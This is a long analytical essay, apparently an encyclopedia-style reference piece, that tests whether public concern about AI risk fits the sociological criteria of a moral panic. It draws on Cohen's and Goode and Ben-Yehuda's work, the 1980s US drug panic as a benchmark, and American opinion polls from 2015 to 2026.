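# Does concern about AI risk fit the criteria of a moral panic? Polls, news coverage and public statements since 2015

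## What a moral panic is and why AI concern has been called one

A moral panic is an episode of intense public alarm about a group of people or their conduct. The public sees the group as a threat to society's values, and the alarm is out of proportion to the harm. The idea comes from sociology, and researchers have applied it to drug scares, street crime, child abuse, immigration and violent films. The phrase has long been common in newspapers and political argument, and more recently some scholars and campaigners have used it for public worry about artificial intelligence (AI). Whether it fits is partly a question of fact, because a moral panic has recognisable features that researchers can look for in polls, news coverage and public statements.

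### Mods and Rockers

The standard account of moral panics starts at Easter 1964 in Clacton, a small holiday resort on the east coast of England. The sociologist Stanley Cohen reconstructed the events in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). It was the coldest Easter Sunday for eighty years, the shops had little trade, and the young visitors were short of things to do. Groups scuffled on the pavements and threw stones, a few people broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Some of the young people were Mods or Rockers, two rival youth styles, though the division was still loose.

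On the Monday, every national newspaper except *The Times* carried a leading report. The *Daily Telegraph* headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen checked the record and found less serious trouble. The police had arrested 97 people, but only 24 faced charges, and only about a tenth of the offenders were charged with violent offences. Nearly all of the 24 did have previous convictions. One charge concerned sevenpence worth of ice-cream. Local estimates put the damage at £513. A few days later, an assistant editor at the *Daily Mirror* admitted that the affair had been "a little over-reported".

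Some of the stories lasted for years. A boy in court at Margate, another resort, told the magistrates he would pay his £75 fine by cheque. This was bravado, because he had no bank account and had never signed a cheque. In 1968 someone at a magistrates' conference was still telling Cohen the story, as proof that fines had no effect on these affluent hordes.

Cohen generalised from this. Every now and then, he wrote, a condition, episode, person or group "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities develop ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. The panic may be forgotten except in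 folklore, or it may lead to changes in the law.

Two terms Cohen used recur throughout the literature. A folk devil is a group or type of person portrayed as wicked and blamed for the threat. Cohen called such figures "visible reminders of what we should not be". A moral entrepreneur is someone who campaigns against a kind of conduct and seeks public support for stamping it out, a phrase Cohen took from the sociologist Howard Becker.

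In an introduction he wrote thirty years later, Cohen said that calling a reaction a moral panic implies that it is exaggerated, not that the problem is imaginary. He also distinguished moral panics from scares about risk. He did not count the British alarm over BSE ("mad cow disease") as a moral panic because the argument was mainly a technical one about danger. He thought this distinction would disappear only if people came to see taking the risk as itself a moral offence. Concern about AI is close to the boundary between the two, because the worry is about a technology, but identifiable companies build it and a critic can call them reckless. Cohen also listed computer hackers and cloning among the subjects that had some of the ingredients of a moral panic but never quite became one.

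### The five attributes

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda proposed another way to identify a moral panic, using five attributes. In *Moral Panic Analysis*, a review of the field, the media scholar Chas Critcher (2008) calls this the attributional model and contrasts it with Cohen's model, which traces a panic in stages from outbreak to aftermath and gives the media a leading role. Goode and Ben-Yehuda put more weight on claims-makers, the people and organisations that publicly assert that a problem exists and needs action.

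Their first criterion is concern, meaning heightened worry about the behaviour of a group or category of people and about the consequences of that behaviour. Opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying are the usual signs of it.

Hostility means that enmity towards the group has increased. People come to treat its members as "the enemy, or an enemy, of respectable society", and see their behaviour as a threat to the values and interests of society or of a sizeable part of it. The group becomes a folk devil, and Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without one. He contrasts a moral panic with a natural disaster. Outsiders may rob flood victims, but nobody thinks the robbers caused the flood.

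The consensus criterion is weaker than its name suggests. It requires "at least a certain minimal measure" of agreement that the threat is real, serious and caused by the group's wrongdoing. This agreement can extend across the whole society or be limited to defined parts of it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) note in the second edition of *Moral Panics* that most panics take hold in particular sectors and leave everyone else puzzled by the concern. Organised opponents, whom they call counter-claims-makers, may dispute a panic while it is happening.

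Disproportionality means that public concern exceeds what the objective harm warrants. Typical signs are inflated or invented statistics and a refusal to notice other activities that do as much harm or more. Goode's example is LSD, which the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called the greatest threat facing the country in 1966, more dangerous than the Vietnam war. Goode and Ben-Yehuda hold that the concept of moral panic depends on disproportionality, but it is also the attribute that critics most often say nobody can measure.

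The last criterion is volatility, meaning that panics erupt suddenly and subside as quickly. The same issue may come back, but no single outbreak can last long. Cohen likewise described a panic as "a splutter of rage which burns itself out" and considered the phrase "permanent moral panic" self-contradictory.

This makes the concept narrower than its everyday use. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention the Y2K problem, the fear in the late 1990s that computers not programmed for the year 2000 would stop working. Experts worried, the media and officials paid it a great deal of attention, and the actual trouble was minor and scattered. They take the example from a catalogue of exaggerated fears by the sociologist Barry Glassner, and say that their own approach adds deviance, morality and a folk devil whom people hold responsible. So an overblown fear of a technology is not enough for a moral panic in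 their sense, which also requires a villain.

### A case: America's missing children

Critcher illustrates the model with the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s. He draws on a 1990 book by the sociologist Joel Best, who did not use the term "moral panic".

In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida. His parents became prominent activists, and a national campaign grew. Polls from the mid-1980s showed widespread concern about child safety, strongest among women, the least educated and the more religious, though people tended to see the danger as one to others. The psychopathic stranger was an obvious target for hostility. There was also consensus among groups that agreed on little else, as doctors, feminists, the New Right, grass-roots organisations and government agencies all pressed the issue.

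The campaign's central claim, that 1.5 million children a year disappeared or were abducted in the United States, is an example of disproportionality. While activists were making this claim, Congress passed a 1982 law that set up a national system for recording missing persons and a 1984 law that created the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. From 1985 journalists disputed the numbers, and attention to the issue declined.

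The murder that set off the campaign was real, and so were the parents' reasons for acting, but the scale of the problem was exaggerated. About four years passed between the Walsh case and the start of the decline, which gives some idea of what "sudden" and "quickly" mean in practice. Britain's first panic about mugging, in 1972 and 1973, lasted 13 months by Critcher's account, and the seaside disturbances that Cohen studied recurred from 1964 to 1966. A rise in worry that has lasted a year or two could therefore still turn out to be a panic.

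New laws are not evidence against volatility either. Goode and Ben-Yehuda expect a panic to leave institutions behind, and the missing-children campaign left two while public attention faded. If governments keep passing AI laws and staffing AI offices, that alone will not show that the public is still worried.

### What people mean by AI risk

Worry about AI covers several fears that have little in common beyond the technology. People fear that it will take their jobs, help students cheat, spread misinformation, entrench racial bias in automated decisions, or let governments and companies use face recognition to watch everyone. Some fear that it could end the human race.

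Two kinds of concern need separate scores. General concern is worry about AI's overall effect on society or daily life, whatever the reason. Extinction concern is worry that AI could end the human race. A call-centre worker may be very worried about AI but think that talk of extinction is science fiction. An enthusiastic user may expect AI to do a great deal of good but still see a small chance of catastrophe. A question about AI in general counts the worker as worried and may miss the user's concern altogether.

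Combining the two could also give a wrong answer about volatility. If extinction fears flared for a few months and died down while worry about work held steady, a combined measure would rise and fall only slightly, hiding the one change that did look like a panic. It would be just as easy to make the opposite mistake and present a large, steady figure for general worry as proof that the public fears extinction.

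People with different concerns about AI may also blame different groups. A worker who expects to lose a job to software may blame the employer, and a teacher who suspects cheating may blame the student. Someone who fears extinction is more likely to blame the companies that build the most powerful systems. Hostility towards one of these groups is therefore not evidence of hostility towards the others.

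### Who has called it a moral panic

The most direct scholarly use of the label is in an academic article, *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), which covers employment, education and ethics. The article defines moral panic as a pattern of discourse marked by "disproportionate threat construction and volatile amplification". This definition keeps two of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five attributes, disproportion and volatility, but leaves out hostility and consensus. The article also describes the classic studies as being about society casting new technologies as the threat, whereas Cohen wrote about young people on a beach.

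They mostly criticise a style of argument. They contrast panic with "pragmatism", by which they mean finding specific faults in AI systems and fixing them. Their examples of panic framing include job losses to driverless vehicles and facial recognition systems that misidentify people because of their race. Much the same problems reappear as examples of pragmatism, but with remedies such as retraining programmes or fairer algorithms. So the same concern can count as panic or pragmatism, depending on whether it comes with a solution. They are harsher only about extinction, and call fears of it "clearly exaggerated" in their introduction.

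That may be a fair criticism of how people talk about AI, but it is weak evidence of a moral panic in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* illustrates the alarm with headlines from *The Guardian* in 2020, *The Times* in 2021 and CNN in 2024, the last about an "extinction-level threat". Three headlines over four years show that editors print alarming things about AI, but not that public worry rose sharply, focused on a culprit and then faded. Other researchers went further, applying the concept to a body of news coverage in a Dutch study of ChatGPT.

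In the press and in politics, people usually use the phrase differently, to tell the other side to calm down. The sociologist David Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, describes this as a standard move in any public conversation about risk, a "deflationary riposte" to hype and hysteria. He was writing well before ChatGPT, but the description suits the organised campaigns against "AI panic" of recent years. People who use the phrase this way don't have to identify a folk devil or cite a poll showing that worry has fallen.

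Garland can see why people want a term like "moral panic" in an age of exaggeration, and there is nothing wrong with having one. But calling a concern a moral panic makes a factual claim as well as dismissing it, and much of that claim can be checked. Concern, hostility, consensus and volatility all describe the public's reaction, so researchers can look for them without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Scoring disproportionality, however, would require an agreed estimate of the harm, which is what the two sides are arguing about.

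Leaving out disproportion limits what any verdict can mean. A panic can form around a real danger, as Cohen insisted, and a calm, lasting, widely shared worry can still be mistaken. If AI concern had the other four attributes, the case for calling it a moral panic would still lack the one Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought fundamental. If it clearly lacked one of those four, it would not be a moral panic by their criteria, whatever the size of the danger. The record since 2015 can settle the narrower question of whether public worry about AI has spiked and faded, as attention to missing children did, or has been stable and broad.

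## How the criteria can be turned into tests

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's attributes are descriptions that will fit almost any public worry if the person applying them picks the evidence afterwards. That person could use either a rise or a fall of ten points in one poll as evidence of a panic, by calling the rise its start or the fall its end. Each attribute therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for which data count and what result would be evidence against a panic.

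### Evidence for concern, hostility and consensus

The best evidence of concern is a trend question, which one pollster repeats in the same words at different dates. The criterion requires heightened concern, so the change matters more than the level. If half the public were worried about AI in every survey for ten years, concern would be high but would not have risen, which would count against a panic. A panic should produce a rise well beyond sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way in a poll of a thousand people.

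News coverage and new laws are weaker evidence of public worry than polls. *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) reports an objection by the sociologist Sheldon Ungar that researchers often had no vigilante groups, boycotts or protests to point to, so they used media coverage or legislation as a stand-in for public worry. Journalists and legislators are several steps removed from the public, so heavy coverage or new legislation may not reflect how the public feels. Hier concedes that this fairly describes much of the research. News counts can therefore only supplement findings from polls.

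Hostility can be tested using polls about who is to blame, public statements about those people, and records of protests, boycotts, threats and attacks. In a panic, hostility would grow towards an identifiable group whom people regard as wicked. Distrust is not enough, since people can distrust estate agents, for example, without thinking them a threat to society's values. Worry with no culprit counts against a panic, as does blame that keeps moving from one group to another. An attack by one person does not show that hostility is common.

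With AI, the obvious candidates for blame are rich and well connected, and sociologists disagree about whether such people can be folk devils. David, Rohloff and colleagues review this disagreement in *The Idea of Moral Panic*, using the bankers whom the public blamed for the 2008 financial crisis. Cohen thought that corporate criminals had joined the usual folk devils, whereas Critcher held that bankers are too much part of the established order to be demonised for long. If Critcher is right, hostility towards AI executives could never count as evidence of a moral panic, and finding none would not be evidence either way. A fairer test would allow powerful people to qualify as folk devils and then check whether they do. This also fits Goode and Ben-Yehuda's model, which allows panics to start among ordinary people as well as elites.

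The consensus criterion requires agreement within only one part of society. Polls that break answers down by party, age, sex, education or country are the best evidence. A majority on all three points within one such group would fit a panic. If people agree that AI is worrying but disagree about whose fault it is, the criterion is only partly met. Hier complains that the phrase "a designated segment" of society is vague, and it does need a limit. The segment has to be defined by something other than worry about AI, as Republicans, teachers and Canadians are, because a group defined by its alarm will always agree that AI is alarming.

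### Four shapes a series can take

Volatility concerns how worry changes over time, so testing for it requires repeated measurements rather than a single poll. Most of the possible patterns fit one of four shapes.

The volatility criterion describes a spike and fade, in which a figure jumps suddenly and then drops most of the way back. In a step to a plateau, the figure also jumps suddenly but stays near its new level. In a steady climb, it rises without a sudden start and does not fall. Neither of the last two patterns counts as volatile, though a step looks exactly like a spike until enough time has passed for a fall to show.

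A fall followed by a rebound is harder to classify. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow an issue to return, so a second rise does not rule out an earlier panic. If the figure dropped nearly to where it started before recovering, the series contains two volatile outbreaks. If it lost only a few points and regained them, the change is ordinary fluctuation in a lasting concern.

"Most of the way back" needs a number. This reference uses a device of its own, the retention ratio, which does not come from the sociological literature:

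retention ratio = (later value − baseline) ÷ (peak − baseline)

The ratio is the share of the rise that remains. The baseline is the last reading before the rise. A ratio that falls below a quarter within about three years of the peak counts here as a fade, and one that stays above three quarters for that long counts as a plateau. Anything in between is a partial fade, which is weak evidence either way. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the ratio is more informative than the label.

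The ratio is useless in some cases. It equals 1 by definition when the latest reading is also the highest, as in a steady climb. When the rise is tiny, the ratio magnifies noise. For example, a series that goes from 40% to 43% and then to 41% has a ratio of a third, but all three readings could reflect the same level of worry.

### The American drug panic as a benchmark

The alarm over drugs in the United States in the late 1980s is a good case for testing the ratio because pollsters asked about it often and Goode and Ben-Yehuda (1994) analysed it themselves in *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s*. Their main evidence is a question about the most important problem facing the country. In *New York Times*/CBS News polls, the share of Americans who named drugs rose from 2% in April 1986 to 13% in August 1986 and 64% in September 1989, then fell to 10% by August 1990. Reason's *Reality Check*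 (1990), a magazine article published that November, reported the same fall.

The retention ratio is therefore (10 − 2) ÷ (64 − 2) = 0.13, which means about an eighth of the rise remained eleven months after the peak.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda give intermediate figures for the decline of 38% in November 1989, 30% in April 1990 and 18% in July 1990, and credit them to the same *New York Times*/CBS polls. That attribution seems to be wrong. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country* gives the same percentages for those months but credits them to Gallup. The ratio of 0.13 is unaffected, because its three figures all come from the *New York Times*/CBS series.

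Gallup's own series provides a second check. It peaked at 63% in September 1989, in a poll Gallup conducted shortly after President George H. W. Bush's televised address on drugs. Pew Research Center (1989) called that figure unparalleled. The series below uses January 1985 as the baseline.

| Gallup poll | Named drugs as the top problem | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 2% | baseline |
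| July 1986 | 8% | |
| September 1988 | 11% | |
| May 1989 | 27% | |
| September 1989 | 63% | peak |
| November 1989 | 38% | 0.59 |
| April 1990 | 30% | 0.46 |
| July 1990 | 18% | 0.26 |
| March 1991 | 11% | 0.15 |
| January 1993 | 6% | 0.07 |

The two pollsters' results agree well. Most of the rise came in the year before the peak, and most of it disappeared within the following year. The choice of baseline makes little difference, since using the highest Gallup reading from 1985 (6%) only lowers the March 1991 ratio from 0.15 to 0.09.

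Missing the peak makes a much bigger difference. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, a US government agency, later published a shorter list of Gallup's results that skips from May 1989 (27%) to July 1990 (18%). Anyone working from that list would get a ratio of 0.64 for July 1990 instead of 0.26, and might conclude that most of the new concern had lasted. Annual surveys about AI could miss a short spike in the same way, so a high ratio is convincing only if there were readings close to the likely peak.

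The drug case also shows why news counts are a poor substitute for polls. Goode and Ben-Yehuda counted articles on drug topics in an index of American and Canadian magazines and found 103 in 1985, 280 in 1986, 116 in 1987, 222 in 1989 and 128 in 1990. Coverage peaked in 1986, when few Americans named drugs as the top problem. It fell nearly to its 1985 level in 1987, then rebounded in 1989, when public concern was highest. A researcher using only the magazine counts would have dated the height of the panic three years too early.

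The baseline matters more here too. The ratio for 1990 is 0.14 measured from 1985, but 0.43 measured from 1979–80, when the same topics produced only 15 articles. When coverage grows for years before it spikes, as it did here, the test needs both calculations, because coverage can fall from its peak without losing the earlier growth.

### Salience is not the same as attitude

The question behind these figures measures salience, the priority people give an issue, rather than how serious they think it is when asked directly. The two can differ widely. In 2000, Gallup found that 83% of Americans called the country's drug problem extremely or very serious, but in March of that year 5% named drug abuse as the most important problem, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

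The drug figures, which fell from 64% to 10%, should therefore be compared with polls in which people name AI, without prompting, as a leading national problem, rather than with questions about attitudes to AI. Americans' answers about the seriousness of drugs stayed high long after the panic had ended, and Gallup still found 73% calling the problem extremely or very serious in 2007. Similarly, if 70% of people said year after year that they were worried about AI, that would be evidence of lasting concern, but it would not rule out a spike in the share naming AI as a leading problem.

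Salience is volatile for another reason that has little to do with panic. People can name only one or a few problems as the most important, so issues compete. Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe a marketplace with limited room at the top, and note that a recession and the Persian Gulf crisis displaced drugs as a top concern. In the Gallup figures in the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, which fit this account, mentions of the economy in general rose from 7% in July 1990 to 24% in March 1991. Some people who stopped naming drugs may have been as worried about them as before.

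Competition from other issues probably doesn't fully explain why public concern about drugs fell. *News media framing sets public opinion that drugs is the country's most important problem* (Fan, 1996) found that changes in the press's description of drugs as a crisis could account for how the poll figure for drugs moved between 1985 and 1994. The figure had also fallen from 63% to 38% by November 1989, well before Iraq invaded Kuwait. A drop in AI's prominence as a public concern would fit a moral panic best if no war or recession had taken its place.

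### Why disproportionality gets no score

Testing for disproportionality requires a measure of public concern, a measure of the harm, and a way to compare them. The sociologists Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders argued in 2002 that this cannot be done. Goode quotes them as saying that the difficulties make disproportionality "virtually useless as an analytic guiding light" and that the whole concept of moral panic is a distraction. Their example was the alarm over LSD in the 1960s, which they argued was in proportion to the threat.

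Goode replied to Cornwell and Linders that if concern and harm have no common scale, nobody can say that the reaction to LSD was proportionate either. This is a good point against them, but it does not show that anyone can measure disproportion, because a critic could drop the claim about LSD and still object that there is no common scale.

He argues more convincingly by comparison, pointing out that alcohol also causes delusions and reckless behaviour and harms fetuses, but attracted nothing like the outrage over LSD in the 1960s. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a weak study that appeared to show that LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A detailed refutation in 1971 received far less attention. These comparisons show that the reaction to LSD was out of proportion, even without an exact scale to measure it.

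Goode also lists clues. One is that atrocity stories circulate and turn out to be false, as when newspapers reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind. Another is that people present rare bad outcomes as typical, while reporters and legislators fail to check whether terrible things are really happening. Politicians may propose suspending constitutional guarantees, and activists may attach their own causes to the alarm. Goode adds words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "scourge" to the list.

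Some of these clues are better than others. False stories and invented numbers are errors that anyone can check. Strong language shows that people are alarmed, but they also use it about real epidemics. Slačálek (2018), in *Morální panika a její kritici*, summarises a similar list from the second edition of *Moral Panics*. That list includes warnings about threats that do not exist and sharp changes over time in the reaction to the same problem. Slačálek still concludes that nobody can judge due proportion scientifically. Garland says that the extent of a problem is always open to dispute, but that solid evidence leads to broad agreement in some cases, while others remain contentious permanently.

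Goode and Ben-Yehuda found that during the drug panic of the 1980s, occasional drug use fell while heavy cocaine use grew. In the hospitals that one federal study followed, lethal cocaine overdoses increased sixfold between 1979 and 1985. Campaigners hardly mentioned these figures and may not have known about them. Their alarm rose at the same time as the harm but had little to do with it.

Claims about future harm are even harder to test. The same drug panic included a forecast that babies exposed to crack cocaine in the womb would grow up into a lost generation. The government's drug policy chief, William Bennett, put their number at 375,000 a year, or one in ten births. Researchers could test the forecast because the children had already been born and doctors could examine them. Within a few years, studies had compared the exposed children with others while allowing for their mothers'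 drinking, smoking, diet and medical care, and most of the supposed effect of cocaine disappeared.

Nobody can do the same for human extinction. It has no past cases to count, and people who think the risk is large and people who think it is small would both expect it not to have happened yet. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten will find almost any level of public worry too low, while someone who thinks it is one in a billion will find a single protest excessive. To score disproportionality, a researcher would have to choose between these estimates. Goode's clues would be more useful for harms that AI is already causing, such as fraud or lost jobs, because the claims can be compared with records. But showing that some claims are inflated would not show that the public's overall worry is too great.

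### What a failed test would mean

If a moral panic must have all five attributes, a test that scores only four can rule out a moral panic but cannot confirm one. The sociologists have not always required all five. Goode writes that some episodes have all the defining features of a moral panic and others "only a portion of them". When Goode and Ben-Yehuda asked whether the drug alarm of 1986 to 1989 was a moral panic, they answered with a "qualified yes". They did not think it a classic or perfect case, because measurable harm had risen along with concern.

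Someone could therefore argue that AI concern is a moral panic that lacks one of the criteria, but how much this matters depends on which one. The drug alarm fell short only on disproportionality, and only in part. It had villains in the dealers, and it rose and fell dramatically. An episode with no folk devil, or an alarm that never subsided, would depart further from what Goode and Cohen described. Relaxing the definition to admit such cases would also leave "moral panic" meaning little more than "many people are worried".

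Concern about AI risk will probably meet some of the criteria and not others. Scoring three out of four as 75% would be misleading, because the criteria differ in kind. The consensus criterion is easy to meet, so meeting it adds little support for the label "moral panic", but a clear absence of hostility or volatility would count heavily against the label.

### Does the list describe moral panics properly?

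Garland finds the five attributes useful but thinks they omit two elements of Cohen's account. One is the moral dimension of the reaction, especially the soul-searching that goes with it. The other is the idea that the offending conduct is a symptom of something wider. Garland's example is the reaction to a series of shootings in Britain in 2007 that killed five people. Prime Minister Tony Blair said the tragedy was not a metaphor for the state of British society. The opposition politician Alan Duncan disagreed, said that Britain needed to be "recivilized", and listed national failings that ranged from violence and cocaine use to children's allergies and poor language skills. According to police figures at the time, murders and gun crime were falling.

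For AI, this would separate people who think a chatbot is a faulty product from people who see it as a sign of what greed or laziness has done to society. Only the second reaction has the quality Garland means. The distinction helps in judging hostility, because a villain in a moral panic has to stand for more than bad engineering. But both additions narrow the concept. They could disqualify an episode that had all five attributes, while one that lacked hostility or volatility would still not qualify.

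Ungar raised a more fundamental challenge in 2001, when he argued that the anxieties typical of modern societies, such as those about nuclear power and pollution, do not follow the pattern of moral panics. In a moral panic, powerful people denounce a weak and disreputable group, but in a dispute about technological risk the accused are often companies or governments, which have experts and press offices and can answer back. Ungar compared the process to roulette because blame passes from one party to another and nobody can be sure where it will stop.

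If that is right, a risk like AI may be bound to fail the hostility test, more because of the type of issue it is than because of the public's state of mind. Failing the test would mean that AI concern is not a moral panic, but people could still be alarmed. The other attributes are still worth testing, because worry about technology or the environment can be volatile without a folk devil. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite earlier work by Ungar showing that, in less than a year in the late 1980s, global warming went from a "celebrity" problem to one that worried the American public relatively little.

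Defenders of the concept have answered Ungar in different ways. Hier thinks Ungar's criticism remains suspect because it lacks a theory of how media messages shape what people believe and do. Even if Hier is right, pollsters can't use a theory of ideology to measure whether worry has risen. Goode accepts part of the distinction, noting that stories about drugs had a moral charge that stories about mad cow disease or bird flu lacked. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, a later chapter by Goode and Ben-Yehuda, separates physical threats from moral ones and argues that researchers can study exaggerated claims about moral threats empirically. Cohen, as David and colleagues report, was willing to extend the term to environmental and corporate wrongdoing, while Critcher wanted to exclude most health and environmental scares.

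This disagreement matters more for concern about extinction than for worry about, say, students cheating. Cheating is a moral offence, so worry about it is a candidate for moral panic on either view. Extinction is a physical threat, so on the narrower view concern about it is a candidate only when people treat those who build AI as wicked and not merely mistaken.

The consensus criterion also has problems. The authorities agreed in Cohen's case, but Garland suggests that this has become rarer, and even in his 2007 example the politicians argued about what the shootings meant. Slačálek argues that factions in a divided society can each mobilise a moral panic through their own media networks. One group may be alarmed about a technology and another about the people trying to restrict it.

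Goode and Ben-Yehuda answer that panics usually take hold in particular sectors, so a divided public does not rule one out. This works for the consensus criterion but makes volatility harder to test, because a national poll can hide a change in one sector. If worry in a group that makes up a tenth of the population jumped from 20% to 80% and everyone else's stayed the same, the national figure would rise by only six points. A flat national trend is therefore good evidence against a panic across the whole society, but ruling one out among teachers, programmers or the readers of a particular newspaper requires separate data over time for that group.

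## Repeated polls on general concern about AI

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times. Most surveys cover only one point in time, however, and comparable data over many years are rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). This section therefore relies mainly on four pollsters who each repeated a broad question about AI in the same or nearly the same words.

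The Monmouth University Poll asked in 2015 and again in 2023 whether AI would do more harm than good to society. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest results of a yearly survey in which Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks a similar question about people's own day-to-day lives.

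| Poll | Method | Answer counted | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University Poll | Telephone | AI would do more harm than good to society | 42% (April 2015), 41% (January 2023) |
| Pew Research Center | Panel, mostly online | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (November 2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
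| Gallup | Online panel | AI does more harm than good | 40% (May 2023), 31% (May 2024), 31% (May 2025), 39% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Telephone | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

### Little change from 2015 to January 2023

Monmouth polled 1,005 adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, and 805 between 26 and 30 January 2023. It asked whether, if computer scientists "really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", this would do more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each. The share expecting more harm than good went from 42% to 41%. The share who thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72% to 73%, and the share who thought such machines would hurt people's quality of life from 54% to 56%. All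 three changes are well within sampling error.

In the meantime, the proportion of the public who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 35%. By January 2023, six in ten knew of products such as ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released two months earlier.

This growth in awareness could have hidden a small rise in pessimism. In 2015, 51% of people who had heard nothing about recent developments expected more harm than good, compared with 33% of those who had heard a lot. By 2023, far fewer people had heard nothing. If the percentages within each group had stayed at their 2015 levels, the overall share expecting more harm than good would have dropped to about 38%. The actual share was three points higher, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

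In 1987 another firm, Cambridge Reports, asked the same question and found that 39% of Americans expected more harm than good. About four in ten also gave that answer in early 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, so on this evidence pessimism about AI was about as common then as it had been decades earlier. The share expecting more good than harm did fall, from 20% in 1987 to 11% in 2015 and 9% in 2023, while the share expecting equal harm and good grew from 29% to 43% and then 46%.

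Worry about human survival did rise in Monmouth's polls. The share of people who were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" went from 44% to 55%. Most of the increase was among the very worried, whose share rose from 16% to 25%.

The 11-point rise is larger than the margin of error for a change between the two polls, which is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Monmouth gave a margin of 5.7 points for 2023 and 3.1 for 2015, which makes 6.5 for the change. But the 2023 margin includes the extra error that weighting and sample design add, and the 2015 margin does not. Without that allowance, the 2023 margin for 805 people would have been about 3.5, so the allowance multiplied it by roughly 1.65. Applying the same factor to 2015 gives a margin of about 5.1 for that year and 7.6 for the change, which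 is still less than 11. By the same standard, the only other opinion that clearly shifted was on armed drones that choose their own targets, which 54% called a bad idea in 2015 and 63% in 2023.

The order of the questions is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 2015 the question about human existence came straight after a list of possible uses of AI. In 2023 Monmouth added questions before it about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI, students cheating, and a federal agency to regulate AI as the government regulates drugs. These could have made people more worried by the time they reached the question about human existence. Answers to the questions about harm to society, jobs and quality of life, which came before the new questions, hardly changed. Some of the 11 points may therefore be due to the added questions, though two polls aren't enough to tell how many.

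The open letters of 2023 can't explain the rise, because Monmouth finished interviewing in January. The letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems came out in March, and the statement by researchers and executives that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority came out in May. The two poll results are equally consistent with a sudden rise in worry after ChatGPT's release and a gradual rise of less than 1.5 percentage points a year since 2015.

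None of the four pollsters has a reading between April 2015 and November 2021. YouGov asks working Americans twice a year how worried they are about automation of their own work, but Our World in Data's chart of the results starts in January 2021. General concern could have risen sharply in 2017 and fallen back by 2019 without appearing in any of these series. Monmouth's figures for 2015 and 2023 match, so any such rise did not last.

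### The jump in 2023

Pew's polls found a rise in concern that came too late for Monmouth's second poll to detect. In mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By early August 2023 the figure was 52%, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Pew surveyed 11,004 adults in 2022, as the news site Science & Enterprise reported, and 11,201 in 2023, so sampling error could account for perhaps two of the 14 points.

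The rise took less than eight months, which is quick enough to fit the start of a panic. Monmouth's flat result in late January suggests that most of the rise came later, though the two pollsters asked different questions.

A smaller study found no such shift. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a survey that Jason Jones and Steven Skiena ran in March 2021 and again in April 2023. They asked whether anyone should build a computer system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Americans weakly favoured building it both times, with no significant change. This result is too weak to cast doubt on Pew's, because each sample had fewer than 500 people and the researchers had to switch survey platforms between waves when Google closed the one they had used.

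Pew's figures don't support the explanation that the jump in concern came from more people having heard of AI. Concern rose from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. The share who had heard a lot rose by only seven points, to 33%. Because this group was less worried than those who had heard a little, people moving into it from that group should have lowered overall concern slightly.

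The policy analyst Daniel Castro made a different objection in TechNewsWorld. He argued that people who answered Pew in 2021 "were thinking about very different technologies" from the language models they had in mind two years later. He has a point, and it applies even more strongly to comparisons with 1987, when Monmouth's question was about something almost nobody had used. It is less of a problem for the 2023 jump, which happened within a few months. Castro's argument offers a reason for the rise in concern, but people who became worried about a new kind of product are still more worried than they were.

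Pew also changed its wording after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. It dropped the definition in December 2022, and the figure rose only from 37% to 38%. The jump came between two surveys with identical wording, so the December 2022 figure is the right baseline for the retention ratio, the share of a rise that remains at a later date.

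For 2025 the ratio is (50 − 38) ÷ (52 − 38) = 0.86. For 2026 it is 1.00, because the figure was back at 52%. Using the 2021 reading as the baseline changes the 2025 ratio only to 0.87. Sampling error could account for the two-point dip and recovery, since the polls had margins of error of 1.6 and 1.8 points.

Pew asked only once in 2023, so its polls may have missed a higher peak in, say, June that had already passed by August. The missed peak would have to have been above 94% for the series to count as a spike and fade, because only then would the 52% in 2026 represent less than a quarter of the rise. A missed peak of 57% or more would turn the plateau into a partial fade, which is at least possible.

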